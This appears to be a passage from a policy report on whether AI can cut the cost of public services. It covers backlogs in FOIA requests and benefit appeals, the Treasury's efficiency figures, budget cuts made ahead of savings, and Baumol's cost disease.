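The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies. In a self-assessment for 2024, almost a fifth of agencies reported using AI or machine learning to process requests, according to OGIS (2025), the federal FOIA ombudsman. The next year, staff across the government processed far more requests per person, but the queue still grew. The request and staffing figures, for years ending in September, come from the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026); output per staff member is calculated from them.

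| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 | +14% |
| Requests processed | 1,499,265 | 1,635,055 | +9% |
| Full-time staff | 5,628 | 4,823 | −14% |
| Requests processed per staff member | 266 | 339 | +27% |
| Overdue requests at year end | 267,056 | 339,671 | +27% |
| Average days for a simple request | 44 | 49 | +11% |
| Overdue appeals at year end | 5,382 | 11,652 | +117% |

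The loss of staff offset most of the gain. If the agencies had kept the previous year's staff and each person had still processed 339 requests, they would have completed about 1.9 million, enough to handle every new request and start on the backlog.

Nobody knows how much of the 27% came from AI. Agencies closed about half of all requests for procedural or administrative reasons, such as finding no records, and some of those may have been quick to close. Some staff also worked in their own time. In a survey for the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), one employee said they "sometimes took leave to do the cases and catch up".

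AI's part in the extra demand is just as unclear. Of the 193 eligible staff in the survey, 46% had received requests that they believed AI had written, and half didn't know whether they had. Most of those who had received them thought they made up 10% or less of requests. Requests had also grown faster in the two previous years, by 29% and then 25%.

The reported cost of the work fell from about $723m to $661m while output per person rose. But HM Treasury would probably not count the reduction as a cash-releasing saving, because performance got worse.

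### Putting AI at the bottleneck

Faster work shortens waits when it speeds up the step that is holding cases back, and the gain need not be enormous. The IFS estimates that 13% more capacity would have prevented the rise in the backlog of benefit appeals since 2021–22. Special educational needs appeals would have needed 21% more, and immigration and asylum appeals 35%. So if the tribunal had made a 15% gain like the officer's, it could have kept the benefits backlog from growing.

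Tribunals could finish more cases by reducing adjournments, where a hearing has to stop on the day and resume later. The IFS found that adjournments in benefit and immigration appeals have risen from around 10–15% of hearings in 2010 to 20–25%. If a tribunal cut them from 25% to 15%, it would finish 85 out of every 100 hearings instead of 75, which is 13% more. An AI tool that spotted missing documents a fortnight before the hearing might prevent some adjournments, though this is a guess.

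The number of benefit appeals is also rising. In April to June 2026 the tribunal received 46,000, 55% more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000. It would now need to close almost 50% more to stop the queue from growing.

A service can also redesign the process so that fewer cases reach the bottleneck. The Fair Work Commission is testing a scheme in which staff contact both sides of a dismissal dispute within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and try to settle it informally. Early results suggest many cases can end this way. The scheme doesn't depend on AI, but staff could use the time AI saves them to do this work.

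In adult social care, the bottleneck may be social workers' time. In *AI can unlock productivity in public services*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle mentions a council that claims AI saved its staff 44% of their administrative time and let them start reducing a backlog. If administration took half their week (a hypothetical figure), that would free 22% of their time and let them handle about 28% more cases. The council's claim is plausible because the same people do the paperwork and the assessments.

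Brazil's social security agency, INSS, cut its queue from 3.13 million requests in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July, according to O Popular's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026). The number of people waiting more than 45 days fell by 80% between January and July. It is hard to credit automation with much of this, because the agency was making a special effort before an election. Brazil's federal audit court also found in June that the agency's system for granting some benefits automatically had only partly achieved its aim of shorter queues, as Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports. The court found that the system could award people less than they were due, because it ignored records with unresolved errors and didn't give claimants a chance to correct them.

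INSS also refused about 669,000 people a month in early 2026, up from 402,000 in 2021. If many of them appeal or apply again, part of the queue will return, much as it did in the British asylum system.

### A long queue can still serve more people

When the benefits team decides 575 claims a week instead of 500, an extra 3,900 people a year get an answer, even if the wait stays at 20 weeks. Some of the new applicants may be disabled people who were always entitled to the money but couldn't manage the form, and the benefit exists to pay people like them. The National Audit Office lists such legitimate demand, along with poor-quality submissions and fraud, among the ways other people's use of AI can add to a public body's workload.

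One way to tell them apart is to check whether the extra applicants succeed as often as earlier ones did. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025, to 3,490, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492. The office received roughly 1,200 more complaints but opened only about 80 more inquiries, which suggests that most of the extra complaints gave it little to investigate, although it may also have lacked the staff to open more cases.

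It is probably too early to tell whether the surge in new British benefit appeals reflects unmet need. Claimants won 60% of their hearings in April to June 2026, the same share as a year earlier. But the appeals that the tribunal closed in that quarter were 37 weeks old on average, so it had probably not yet heard most of the new ones.

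## Why do the savings rarely appear in departments' budgets?

A shorter queue helps claimants but doesn't change what the benefits office spends. Spending falls only if someone cuts a post or ends a contract, and that person is often not the one who noticed the gain.

| What has to happen | Who usually decides | When spending falls | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a vacancy unfilled | Team manager, within a staffing limit | When the person leaves | Colleagues may not be able to do the work |
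| Remove a filled post | Senior officials, after consulting unions | After the notice period | The exit payment |
| End or shrink a contract | Budget holder and the commercial team | At expiry or a break date | Fixed terms and minimum charges |
| Switch off an old system | Technology director, with every team that uses it | When the last team has moved | One remaining team can keep the whole system running |

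Cutting posts and replacing old systems both take time to save money. If an office cuts a post that costs £50,000 a year and pays its holder £50,000 to leave, it saves nothing in the first year. If nine out of ten teams have moved to a new case system, the office may still pay nearly the full price of the old one while also paying for the new one.

### What the Treasury counted in 2025–26

HM Treasury reported in October 2026 that departments had achieved £16.4bn of efficiencies and savings in the previous financial year. This was 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets (excluding depreciation and overseas aid), against a target of 2%. Gains from AI are most likely to appear in the £9.2bn of efficiencies, because the other £7.2bn came from changes such as lower demand and cancelled plans. Health accounted for £6.4bn of the efficiencies.

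The Treasury divides the £9.2bn by type:

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | £2,590m | 28.2% |
| Other | £2,398m | 26.1% |
| Workforce and organisation | £1,934m | 21.0% |
| Markets and competition | £1,364m | 14.8% |
| Estates and condition | £539m | 5.9% |
| Technology and digital transformation | £366m | 4.0% |

The six amounts add up to within £1m of the published total, a difference due to rounding. The technology line, £366m, is about 0.1% of the day-to-day budgets and less than 1% of the £45bn a year that the government once said digital reform could be worth.

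The technology line is a poor measure of AI. It includes moving services online, closing old systems and any kind of automation, so AI may be only a small part of it. It can also leave out some effects of AI, because departments can report digital process redesign under "policy and service redesign", and a post that AI made unnecessary could easily appear under "workforce and organisation".

The "other" category holds a quarter of the total, and nobody has broken it down. About 80% of it is a lump sum from NHS England. If technology made up the same share of "other" as it does of the rest, technology savings would rise by about £130m to roughly £500m. Even three times the published technology figure would be £1.1bn, or 12% of all efficiencies.

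The National Audit Office has not audited these figures. Departments supplied them, and the Treasury checked them with the departments' own finance teams. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) calls on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the last government did. The release is a one-off, and from 2026–27 the large departments will report against their targets in their own annual accounts, which may make it harder to track technology savings across government.

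A department can report an efficiency in these statistics even when its spending rises, because it compares what it spent with a baseline, which is what it would have expected to spend without the change. Suppose the benefits office spent £50m last year and expected to need £53m this year because of pay rises and extra claims. If it handles those claims for £52m, it can report an efficiency of £1m although its spending has risen by £2m. This is a reasonable way to count, since the office spent £1m less than it otherwise would have. But anyone who looks only at the budget may miss the saving, and the size of the saving depends on whether the £53m was an honest estimate.

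Two of the Treasury's examples involve technology, although it doesn't describe either as AI. HMRC, the tax authority, made about £26m of efficiencies by retiring old systems and cutting back on software licences and hosting. The Department for Work and Pensions made about £24m of efficiencies by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to phone.

Both gains are easier to turn into money than a few minutes saved on an email. When HMRC switches off a system, it stops paying for it. When fewer people phone, the call centre can leave a vacancy unfilled, because its staff share one queue. An AI chatbot that actually prevented calls could save money in the same way. By contrast, the Cabinet Office made £42m of efficiencies, more than either of these, largely by controlling what departments spend on communications and marketing.

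### Why a manager might keep quiet

A manager who reports a gain risks losing the money. Two offices might each have a budget of £50m and an AI tool that frees £2m of staff time. The first manager reports the gain, and the finance director cuts that office's budget to £48m. The second says nothing and lets staff catch up on old cases. A year later, ministers cut every office's budget by 15%. The first office's budget falls to £40.8m, and its manager has to find the full £7.2m elsewhere. The second office's budget falls to £42.5m, but its manager can put the £2m towards the £7.5m cut.

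Finance directors could keep managers from hiding savings by measuring every cut against the budget from before the tool arrived, so that early savings counted towards later targets. They could also let teams keep part of what they save. The finance ministry would give up some of the cash, but it would still get more than it does when a saving is hidden. It is hard to know how often managers hide gains, because hidden gains leave no record. Many also have a legitimate reason not to report them, since a team with a backlog can use the time.

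Staff have a similar reason for caution. Laidlaw (2026), president of the PCS, the largest civil service union, writes in *The challenge of AI* that recent workforce plans have tied AI to large efficiency savings, and that productivity gains could lead to job losses and more intense work. If caseworkers expect a colleague to lose their job because of the time savings they report, they will probably report less time saved. In October 2026 the union was preparing to ballot about 170,000 members on strike action, and its demands included guarantees against compulsory redundancies, according to Kaye (2026), in *The Re:View 16 October 2026*. With such a guarantee, departments would have to rely on resignations and voluntary exits to reduce staff, and these don't necessarily happen where AI has saved time.

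A whole department has the opposite incentive. Its leaders have a target to meet and supply the figures themselves, so they have reason to label as much as possible an efficiency. The Treasury's total could therefore overstate what departments achieved overall and still miss gains that teams kept to themselves.

### Budgets that fall before the gains exist

Finance ministries know this, and one response is to cut the budget first and leave managers to find the savings. At the Spending Review of June 2025, UK departments agreed to cut their administration budgets, which pay for running a department rather than for front-line services, by 16% by 2029–30. The Cabinet Office puts the saving at £2.2bn a year, six times the total savings that departments reported under technology in 2025–26.

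The number of jobs at stake depends on the cost of an administrative post, as the calculation in *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* (Markson, 2026) shows. The Institute for Fiscal Studies worked out that administrative headcount would have to fall by 18%, slightly more than the budget would, because public sector pay is officially forecast to rise half a percentage point a year faster than prices. The Institute for Government then divided the £11.2bn spent on pay from administration budgets by the cost of a typical civil servant, including pension and national insurance contributions.

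The 18% comes to about 40,000 jobs at the median salary for all civil servants (£35,680), or 29,000 at the median for core departments (£49,055). The better-known figure of 40,000 is the top of this range, and the Institute for Government thinks the true number is probably somewhere between the two. Core department staff are more likely to be paid from administration budgets, but the salary data for them are less reliable.

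The Copilot trial suggests that AI alone could not easily produce a cut of this size. A head office with 1,000 staff on the administration budget would have to lose 180 posts. In the benefits office example, users' reported time savings equalled 59 posts, or about five after the more cautious discounts. Newer tools may well save more, but they would have to save about 80 minutes per person per day, with no leakage, to cover all 180 posts.

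Almost every department accepted a cut of 15% to 17%, although their work differs greatly. The Institute for Fiscal Studies thinks such similar cuts "make little sense" and will make the savings harder to deliver. If AI could replace a fifth of the administrative work in one department and a twentieth in another, a plan that relied on AI would presumably set different targets for them.

Administration budgets are also small, at 1% of total public spending in 2024–25, so even abolishing them would barely change the public finances. The Institute for Fiscal Studies sees much more scope for savings in the day-to-day delivery of services, where the government planned almost £14bn of efficiency gains by 2028–29, including about £9bn from the NHS.

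The spending plans already include those gains. They imply that productivity, measured against the quantity of staff, equipment and other inputs, will grow by 1% a year, compared with an average of 0.2% between 1997 and 2019. The institute estimates that the government would need another £9bn in 2028–29 to provide the services it has promised if it achieves only half of the planned improvement, and another £18bn if productivity doesn't improve at all. The institute thinks AI could raise productivity but considers the size of its contribution very uncertain.

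In the Budget of November 2025, the government asked departments for another £2.8bn in savings in 2028–29, rising to £4.9bn by 2031. Departments have until the 2027 Spending Review to explain how they will find the savings, according to Civil Service World's *Budget 2025*. The Institute for Government called this a "cart-before-the-horse approach", as Markson reports, and noted that the savings fall due just before a general election.

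### The Budget of October 2026

Andy Burnham's government kept the aim of a smaller state. In July 2026 the new prime minister said that the civil service must shrink and become more strategic (Civil Service World, *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says*, 2026). Economists advised the chancellor, John Healey, against simply writing in more savings. *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions* (Harvey-Rich, 2026) argued that departments should first deliver the ambitious plans they already had. Helen Miller, the director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, warned that pencilling in cuts the chancellor had no intention of making would turn the Budget into "a work of fiction" (quoted in Kaye).

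On 28 October Healey announced a "digital overhaul" of government to help reduce spending. It includes a review of productivity and AI in the NHS, "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin" (Pye, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Moving an hour of a nurse's time from admin to patients doesn't reduce spending, because the hospital still pays for that hour. The NHS could pursue both aims by using some of the freed time for care and some to cut overtime or agency staff, but it can't count the same hour towards both.

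In its response, *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* (2026), the Institute for Government complained that the government needed to back up its ambitious announcements. Much of the detail may have to wait, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) looks ahead to a ten-year plan and the next spending review, in 2027, when departments must also account for the savings the previous chancellor asked of them.

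### A smaller budget is not evidence that AI paid for it

Administration budgets can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The Institute for Fiscal Studies points out that the coalition government made larger cuts to them in the early 2010s, a decade before civil servants could use chatbots to draft briefings. Departments can reduce these budgets by freezing pay, stopping some of their work, or giving the remaining staff more to do.

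The Department for Business and Trade shows how hard it will be to separate savings due to AI from those due to budget cuts. Its analysts found no evidence that time savings from Copilot had improved productivity. In June 2025 the department agreed to cut its administration budget by 15%, and by January 2026 the Institute for Government understood that the department was running a voluntary exit scheme. In July 2026 *Technology cannot replace trust*, an article in Civil Service World, criticised the department's "AI-enabled" restructure. The restructure may rest on better tools, since AI has improved since the Copilot pilot, but the department had already agreed to the lower budget and would have had to shrink anyway. If its wage bill falls, ministers will be able to attribute the saving to AI, and nobody will be able to check whether they are right.

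Canada's federal budget of November 2025 combined AI spending with staff cuts, but the timing suggests that the spending did not cause the cuts. The budget provided roughly C$926m over five years for AI infrastructure and planned to reduce the public service to about 330,000 people by 2028–29, from a peak of about 368,000 in 2023–24. The public service had already lost about 10,000 people by March 2025, and that summer the finance minister told departments to find savings of up to 15%. Much of the AI money was for large-scale computing capacity, which researchers and companies can also use and which does not in itself reduce the number of clerks that departments need.

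New Zealand has also written the savings into its plans in advance. Its 2026 Budget counts on NZ$2bn from "future baseline reductions", meaning cuts to what agencies would otherwise receive in later years, and moves NZ$424m of savings to front-line services. The New Zealand Government's *Public service transformation* (2026) attributes these savings to higher productivity and efficiency, but doesn't name AI as the source. Because some of the money will pay for other services, an agency could make a real saving without total public spending falling.

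### New bills, and who pays them

AI also adds costs to the budgets it is supposed to shrink. At the list price used for the benefits office, licences for a head office of 1,000 cost about £277,000 a year. Based on the Institute for Government's lower salary figure, a post costs about £50,000 including pension and national insurance contributions, so the office has to remove five or six posts to pay for the licences before any further post cuts count towards its 16%.

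Charges based on use are harder to plan for than licences. If a chatbot answers twice as many questions, its computing costs may roughly double, whereas salaried staff cost the same however busy they are. Prices for a given quality of AI tend to fall, but departments may respond by using the tools more or choosing better ones. A finance director setting a budget three years ahead can't easily tell whether spending will rise or fall.

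The cost of checking AI output is harder to see than either of these costs. When a caseworker spends five minutes comparing an AI summary with the original letters, the accounts record that time as ordinary salary. The office may know exactly what it pays for the software but not what it pays staff to check the output. The Treasury requires departments to subtract the costs of achieving an efficiency, but they can't subtract the cost of checking if they don't know what it is.

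Costs and savings can also fall in different departments. If the technology department builds a tool centrally and the benefits office uses it for free, the office's accounts will show a better return than the government as a whole has made. The technology department's day-to-day budget is rising by £242m in 2026–27 and its investment budget by £723m, according to *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (Horton, 2026). That money pays for broadband and other technology as well as AI in government, so the increases don't measure what the savings cost.

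A simple way to detect gains that don't appear in the budget would be to track the *unit cost*, which is what a service spends divided by what it produces. If the benefits office spends £52m and decides 200,000 claims, each decision costs £260. If it introduces AI and decides 220,000 claims for the same £52m, the unit cost falls to about £236.

To do this, the office needs to record the cost of each kind of claim separately and adjust for errors. If simple renewals rose from half of claims last year to two-thirds this year, the average cost could fall without anyone working faster. Departments can keep such records for claims, but it is much harder for the policy advice and planning that administration budgets mostly pay for. As the Institute for Fiscal Studies explains, public services usually have no market price, so statisticians often weight each output by what it cost to produce, and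 some outputs can't sensibly be counted at all. If a department doesn't know what a ministerial briefing cost in 2024, it can't show that AI has made briefings cheaper.

### The case for cutting first

The government's argument for firm limits is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Without a limit, staff tend to spend the time they save on other work, as the Danish workers who used chatbots did. A manager who knows that the budget will be 16% smaller in 2029–30 has a reason to find out which tasks have become shorter, merge teams and close the old system that one office is reluctant to give up. If the government waited for proof of the gains before cutting budgets, it might never cut them, because the people best placed to supply the proof would lose funding by doing so.

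A spending limit also leaves managers more freedom than a limit on staff numbers. The Institute for Government has long argued for limiting "pounds not people", and the government has followed that advice by dropping its predecessor's cap on civil service numbers. A department can meet a headcount target by replacing employees with more expensive consultants, but that won't help it meet a spending target.

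Natural turnover makes the cuts less drastic than they sound. If administrative staff leave at the civil service's usual rate of about 7% a year, a department could cut 18% of its posts in four years by leaving about seven in ten vacancies unfilled, provided the vacancies arise in the right teams.

Ministers have also provided upfront funding. *New £3.25bn transformation fund to cover voluntary exits and digital reform* (Markson, 2025) describes a fund for public service reform that included £150m for voluntary exits. The government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* report the technology department's view that the plans for digital and AI savings are "credible and deliverable in aggregate", provided departments keep investing, especially in basic systems. That condition matters because a department under pressure to cut this year's spending may postpone the investment that would have lowered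 next year's.

Departments have prepared unevenly for job cuts so far. According to Markson, the Institute for Government found that they had not consistently budgeted for the up-front cost of exit schemes. By August 2025 they were aiming for 8,583 voluntary exits over two years. That was less than a third of even the lower estimate of the job cuts needed, though the planned number has probably grown since. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office has told the Cabinet Office and the Treasury to improve their workforce planning.

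Ministers also keep giving the civil service more to do. Dave Penman, leader of the senior civil servants' union, the FDA, complained that successive governments promise a smaller civil service but "keep asking it to do extra things", according to Civil Service World's *Government’s short-term cash injection to rebuild public services hit by inflation*. If AI absorbs that extra work, it may prevent a rise in spending, but the avoided spending won't appear in a budget as a saving.

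A limit can force redesign only if the department still has people who can do it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies warns that savings in central IT or procurement could easily restrict what front-line services can deliver. IT and procurement staff would also have to connect the AI tool to the case system, renegotiate the old contract and switch off the old software. Many of them are paid from the administration budget.

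## Can AI stop the cost of public services from rising?

AI can stop the cost of a public service from rising only if it makes the service more productive year after year, about as fast as the rest of the economy. Public sector pay tends to follow pay elsewhere, so a service whose productivity grows slowly becomes more expensive relative to other things, which economists call the *Baumol effect*. A single improvement lowers the cost only once, so even a department that turns every saved minute into a smaller wage bill can see its costs return to their old level a few years later.

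### One wage, two rates of growth

The idea came from research on theatres and orchestras by the American economists William Baumol and William Bowen. According to a review of their 1966 book, *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, the central difficulty is that there is no effective way to raise the productivity of a string quartet in a concert hall. The players' pay has to rise anyway, or they will eventually find other work.

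Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended the argument to schools, hospitals, police and social services. He divided the economy into a sector where output per hour grows steadily, which includes manufacturing, and one where it grows only occasionally, often because people want the labour itself. Parents care how many children share a teacher, for example, while few buyers of an air conditioner care how many hours went into making it.

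Baumol assumed that labour is the only cost and that wages in both sectors rise in line with productivity in the fast one. In the fast sector, an hour of work costs more each year but also produces more, so the cost of each unit stays the same. In the slow sector, the hour costs more and produces the same. If the slow sector is allowed some growth too, the result is:

> relative cost after *t* years = relative cost today × ((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *h*))^*t*

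Here *g* is yearly productivity growth in the rest of the economy, and *h* is the same for the service. If *g* is 2% and *h* is zero, the relative cost of the service rises by 22% in ten years. The table gives the ten-year change for other values of *g* and *h*.

| Growth elsewhere | Service grows 0% | Service grows 0.2% | Service grows 1% | Service grows 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | +10% | +8% | 0% | −9% |
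| 2% a year | +22% | +19% | +10% | 0% |
| 4% a year | +48% | +45% | +34% | +21% |

The 0.2% column matches the average growth of public service productivity in Britain between 1997 and 2019, and the 1% column matches the government's current plans. If AI raises the service's annual productivity growth from 0.2% to 1%, but also raises the rest of the economy's from 2% to 4%, the service's relative cost rises by 34% in a decade instead of 19%.

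These figures are too high for services with large non-staff costs. Wages made up 62% of costs in Norwegian public administration in 2010 (Borge, Hove and colleagues, 2018, *Cost disease in defense and public administration*). If the other 38% rose only as fast as general prices, the 22% figure would fall to about 14%.

### How long a saving of 26 minutes lasts

Users in the British Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, which is 5.9% of a 7.4-hour day. If the benefits office turned all of that time into lower staffing, a decision that used to cost £100 in wages would cost £94. If real wages then grew by 2% a year, the cost would be back to £100 after three years.

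Without AI, the decision would have cost £106 by then, so the office would still be better off. But a finance minister who had expected spending to stay at the lower level would have to find money to cover the increase.

To hold the cost at £100 without any other improvement, the office would have to cut the labour in each decision by about 2% every year. That would save nearly nine minutes of each working day in the first year and about 80 minutes by the tenth, and the office would have to turn all of that time into fewer paid hours. Baumol thought one-off fixes of this kind were "merely palliatives" in the long run.

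### The part of the job that AI doesn't speed up

The same thing happens inside a single job. Suppose a caseworker spends five hours on a claim, three at a desk and two interviewing the claimant and weighing up the decision. AI halves the desk time every two years but doesn't shorten the other two hours. The caseworker costs £25 an hour, rising by 2% a year in real terms.

| Year | Desk work | Interview and decision | Share of cost that AI can't reduce | Wage cost per claim |
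|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 h | 2 h | 40% | £125 |
| 2 | 1 h 30 min | 2 h | 57% | £91 |
| 4 | 45 min | 2 h | 73% | £74 |
| 6 | 23 min | 2 h | 84% | £67 |
| 10 | 6 min | 2 h | 96% | £64 |
| 20 | under 1 min | 2 h | almost 100% | £74 |

AI improves at the same rate throughout, but the first halving of the time saves an hour and a half, while the fifth saves about six minutes. The cost stops falling after about nine years and then rises, eventually at the full 2% a year.

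With a tool that removed more than half the work, though, the office's cost would take about 46 years to return to £125. The figure for Copilot was only three years because its saving was so small. For most governments, decades of lower costs would be a very good result, even if the tool didn't stop costs from rising.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of the whole economy on similar reasoning. In their model, production consists of many tasks that either people or machines can do, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, develop the model further, treating tasks as "weak links". Every task is essential, so the scarcest ones limit total output however abundant the others become.

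How tightly they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means that more of one task does little to make up for less of another. They then ask how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs:

> output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If it became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by less than 1% with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, or by 2% with σ at 0.5. If AI became infinitely productive at a third of all work by value, which is roughly half of the work that labour is paid for, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3.

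That gain seems remarkably small. The formula keeps the amount of work on all the other tasks unchanged, so the people whose tasks AI took over contribute nothing new. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%. A hospital that automates its paperwork and lets the clerks go spends less. It could provide much more care if it were able to retrain them as nurses, but that is harder than letting them go.

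The history of computing provides some evidence for weak links. In an essay quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti also find that as computing got cheaper, the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers were doing far more.

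The long-run outcome depends on whether some tasks will always be done by people. If AI does 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and never does the other 5%, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level, using the same σ. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, and the Baumol effect returns. If AI can do every task, growth doesn't have this limit.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are automated. These dates deserve little confidence, because Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved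 at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

Others expect the human tasks to disappear much sooner. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to bring growth to 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The two sides may be closer than they seem, since Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also thinks growth will accelerate once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. The optimists also have theoretical support from *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which describes a model by Davidson and colleagues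 in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Very fast growth elsewhere in the economy would have both benefits and drawbacks for a health ministry. If the economy grew by 13% a year and nurses' pay kept up, an hour of nursing would cost 3.4 times as much after ten years.

### Do public services behave as Baumol predicted?

The evidence mostly supports Baumol's theory that services become relatively more expensive when their productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's. The broadest test is *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), in which William Nordhaus used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and shrinking relative output, and they slowed the economy's overall growth as their share of it increased. *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026) also finds some of the patterns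 Baumol described, particularly in the prices of low-productivity sectors.

Borge and colleagues tested the effect on government. Between 1970 and 2012, prices in Norwegian public administration rose by 5.9% a year and in defence by 5.6%, compared with 4.6% in the private sector. Over 42 years, that made public administration about two-thirds more expensive relative to private goods and services. The main driver was rising productivity in manufacturing, as Baumol's model predicts. Political fragmentation had a smaller effect. It presumably raises prices because weak governments find it harder to hold budgets down or push through reforms.

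The Norwegian figures are seriously flawed as evidence that public services stagnate, because statisticians measured government output by its inputs. If an office had decided twice as many claims with the same staff, the figures would have shown no improvement. The "price" of public administration is likewise the price of its inputs, mostly wages. But Borge and colleagues found the same mechanism in restaurants and cafés, which charge customers real prices, so it probably isn't just a result of how government output is measured.

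British statisticians now try to measure the quantity and quality of what public services produce. Heys (2025), in *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, reports that the latest methods could raise estimated annual growth in public service output since 1997 by about half a percentage point. He argues that this challenges the assumption that such services cannot become more productive, and finds that their productivity can rise or fall depending on investment and stable funding. If productivity in Baumol's example service grew by 0.5% a year instead of not at all, the service's relative cost would rise by 16% over ten years instead of 22%.

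The cost of public services would still rise with AI. The IFS estimates that in Britain, a given amount of funding tended to buy less public service over time between 1997 and 2019. Productivity measured against staff, equipment and other inputs did better in the second half of that period, growing 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2019. Budgets were tight in that decade, so services can evidently become more productive when they have to, though not by 2% a year.

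Provisional figures suggest that the recovery from the pandemic has recently stalled or slowed. If the government carries out its plans, the same services will cost 2.3% less to provide in 2028–29 than they otherwise would. The potential savings are much larger over the long term. The IFS cites official projections in which health spending reaches 10.7% of GDP in 2073–74 if NHS productivity grows quickly, and 20.1% if it grows slowly.

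### Can a richer country simply pay more?

The Baumol effect is a sign of economic progress, because services become relatively more expensive only when something else becomes cheaper to produce. Suppose that out of every 100 workers in a country, 20 work in public services and 80 produce everything else. If productivity grows 2% a year in the private sector and not at all in public services, the same 80 people produce 22% more after ten years. The country can keep all its public services and have 22% more of everything else, while services still take 20% of its income.

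Taxes have to rise only if people want more public services as they get richer, which they usually do. For services and private consumption to grow equally, about three more workers in every 100 would have to move into public services. Both would then grow by 17%, and public services would take 23% of income. The country could afford this, but a government that has promised not to raise taxes couldn't do it.

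The country could also decide to have fewer services as they get more expensive. Borge and colleagues mention an earlier study of Norway from 1880 to 1990, in which the relative price of public services rose but demand for them fell enough that the higher price didn't increase spending. A stable budget can therefore hide the effect of rising prices, because some people no longer get a service.

AI may make the extra cost harder to cover with taxes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models public finances in the 27 EU countries, most of which tax wages more heavily than income from capital. In the main scenario, machines take over an additional 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If public services expand in line with what people want, government deficits still rise by nearly 1% of the economy's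 output.

The Baumol effect accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of this rise in the deficit. Nearly all of the rise comes from income moving from workers to the owners of capital, who pay less tax on it. Deficits also rise when AI advances as fast in public services as in the private sector. Public services spend a larger share of their budgets on wages than the private sector does, so their costs rise more when automation pushes wages up.

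In this model, deficits would fall by 1.5% of output if governments instead kept services at their present level. AI could also pay for services to grow by 7.3% without making deficits worse, but a richer public would want them to grow by 11.3%. The result also depends on AI replacing labour. Pressure on budgets would ease if AI mainly made workers more productive, and did so more in public services than elsewhere.

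Bastani and colleagues hold tax rates fixed, but governments can change them. They cite theoretical work by Andersen and Kreiner, who show that a government facing the Baumol effect can adjust income tax to preserve services without making any household worse off. In Andersen and Kreiner's model, average tax rates rise at every income level, but incomes rise too. The model has no capital, so it leaves out the shift in the tax base that AI may cause.

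### What if AI holds wages down?

Baumol's argument depends on wages in a service keeping up with wages elsewhere. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could prevent this, because workers can leave for better-paid jobs. AI might prevent it by reducing the number of those jobs. If insurers and banks need far fewer claims handlers, the benefits office can recruit caseworkers without matching 2% pay rises, and the cost of each benefits decision will grow more slowly or fall.

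This would help some services more than others. Caseworkers compete for jobs with other office staff, whose work AI can increasingly do. Care workers and nurses have skills that are harder for AI to replace, and their pay might rise faster as other jobs disappear and demand for care grows. Government offices could then become cheaper to run while hospitals become more expensive.

Lower wages would not necessarily fix the budget either, because they also reduce tax revenue. Bastani and colleagues tested a version of their model with a fixed amount of capital, in which automation lowers wages. If services followed demand, the deficit in the main scenario still rose, though by less.

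### When an agent does the whole task

Most of the government trials tested assistants that help someone do a task slightly faster. Hoskins distinguishes this kind of gain from "substitution", where a different, more productive method replaces the task. Substitution changes Baumol's arithmetic because when software does a task from start to finish, the cost depends on the price of computing rather than the caseworker's wage.

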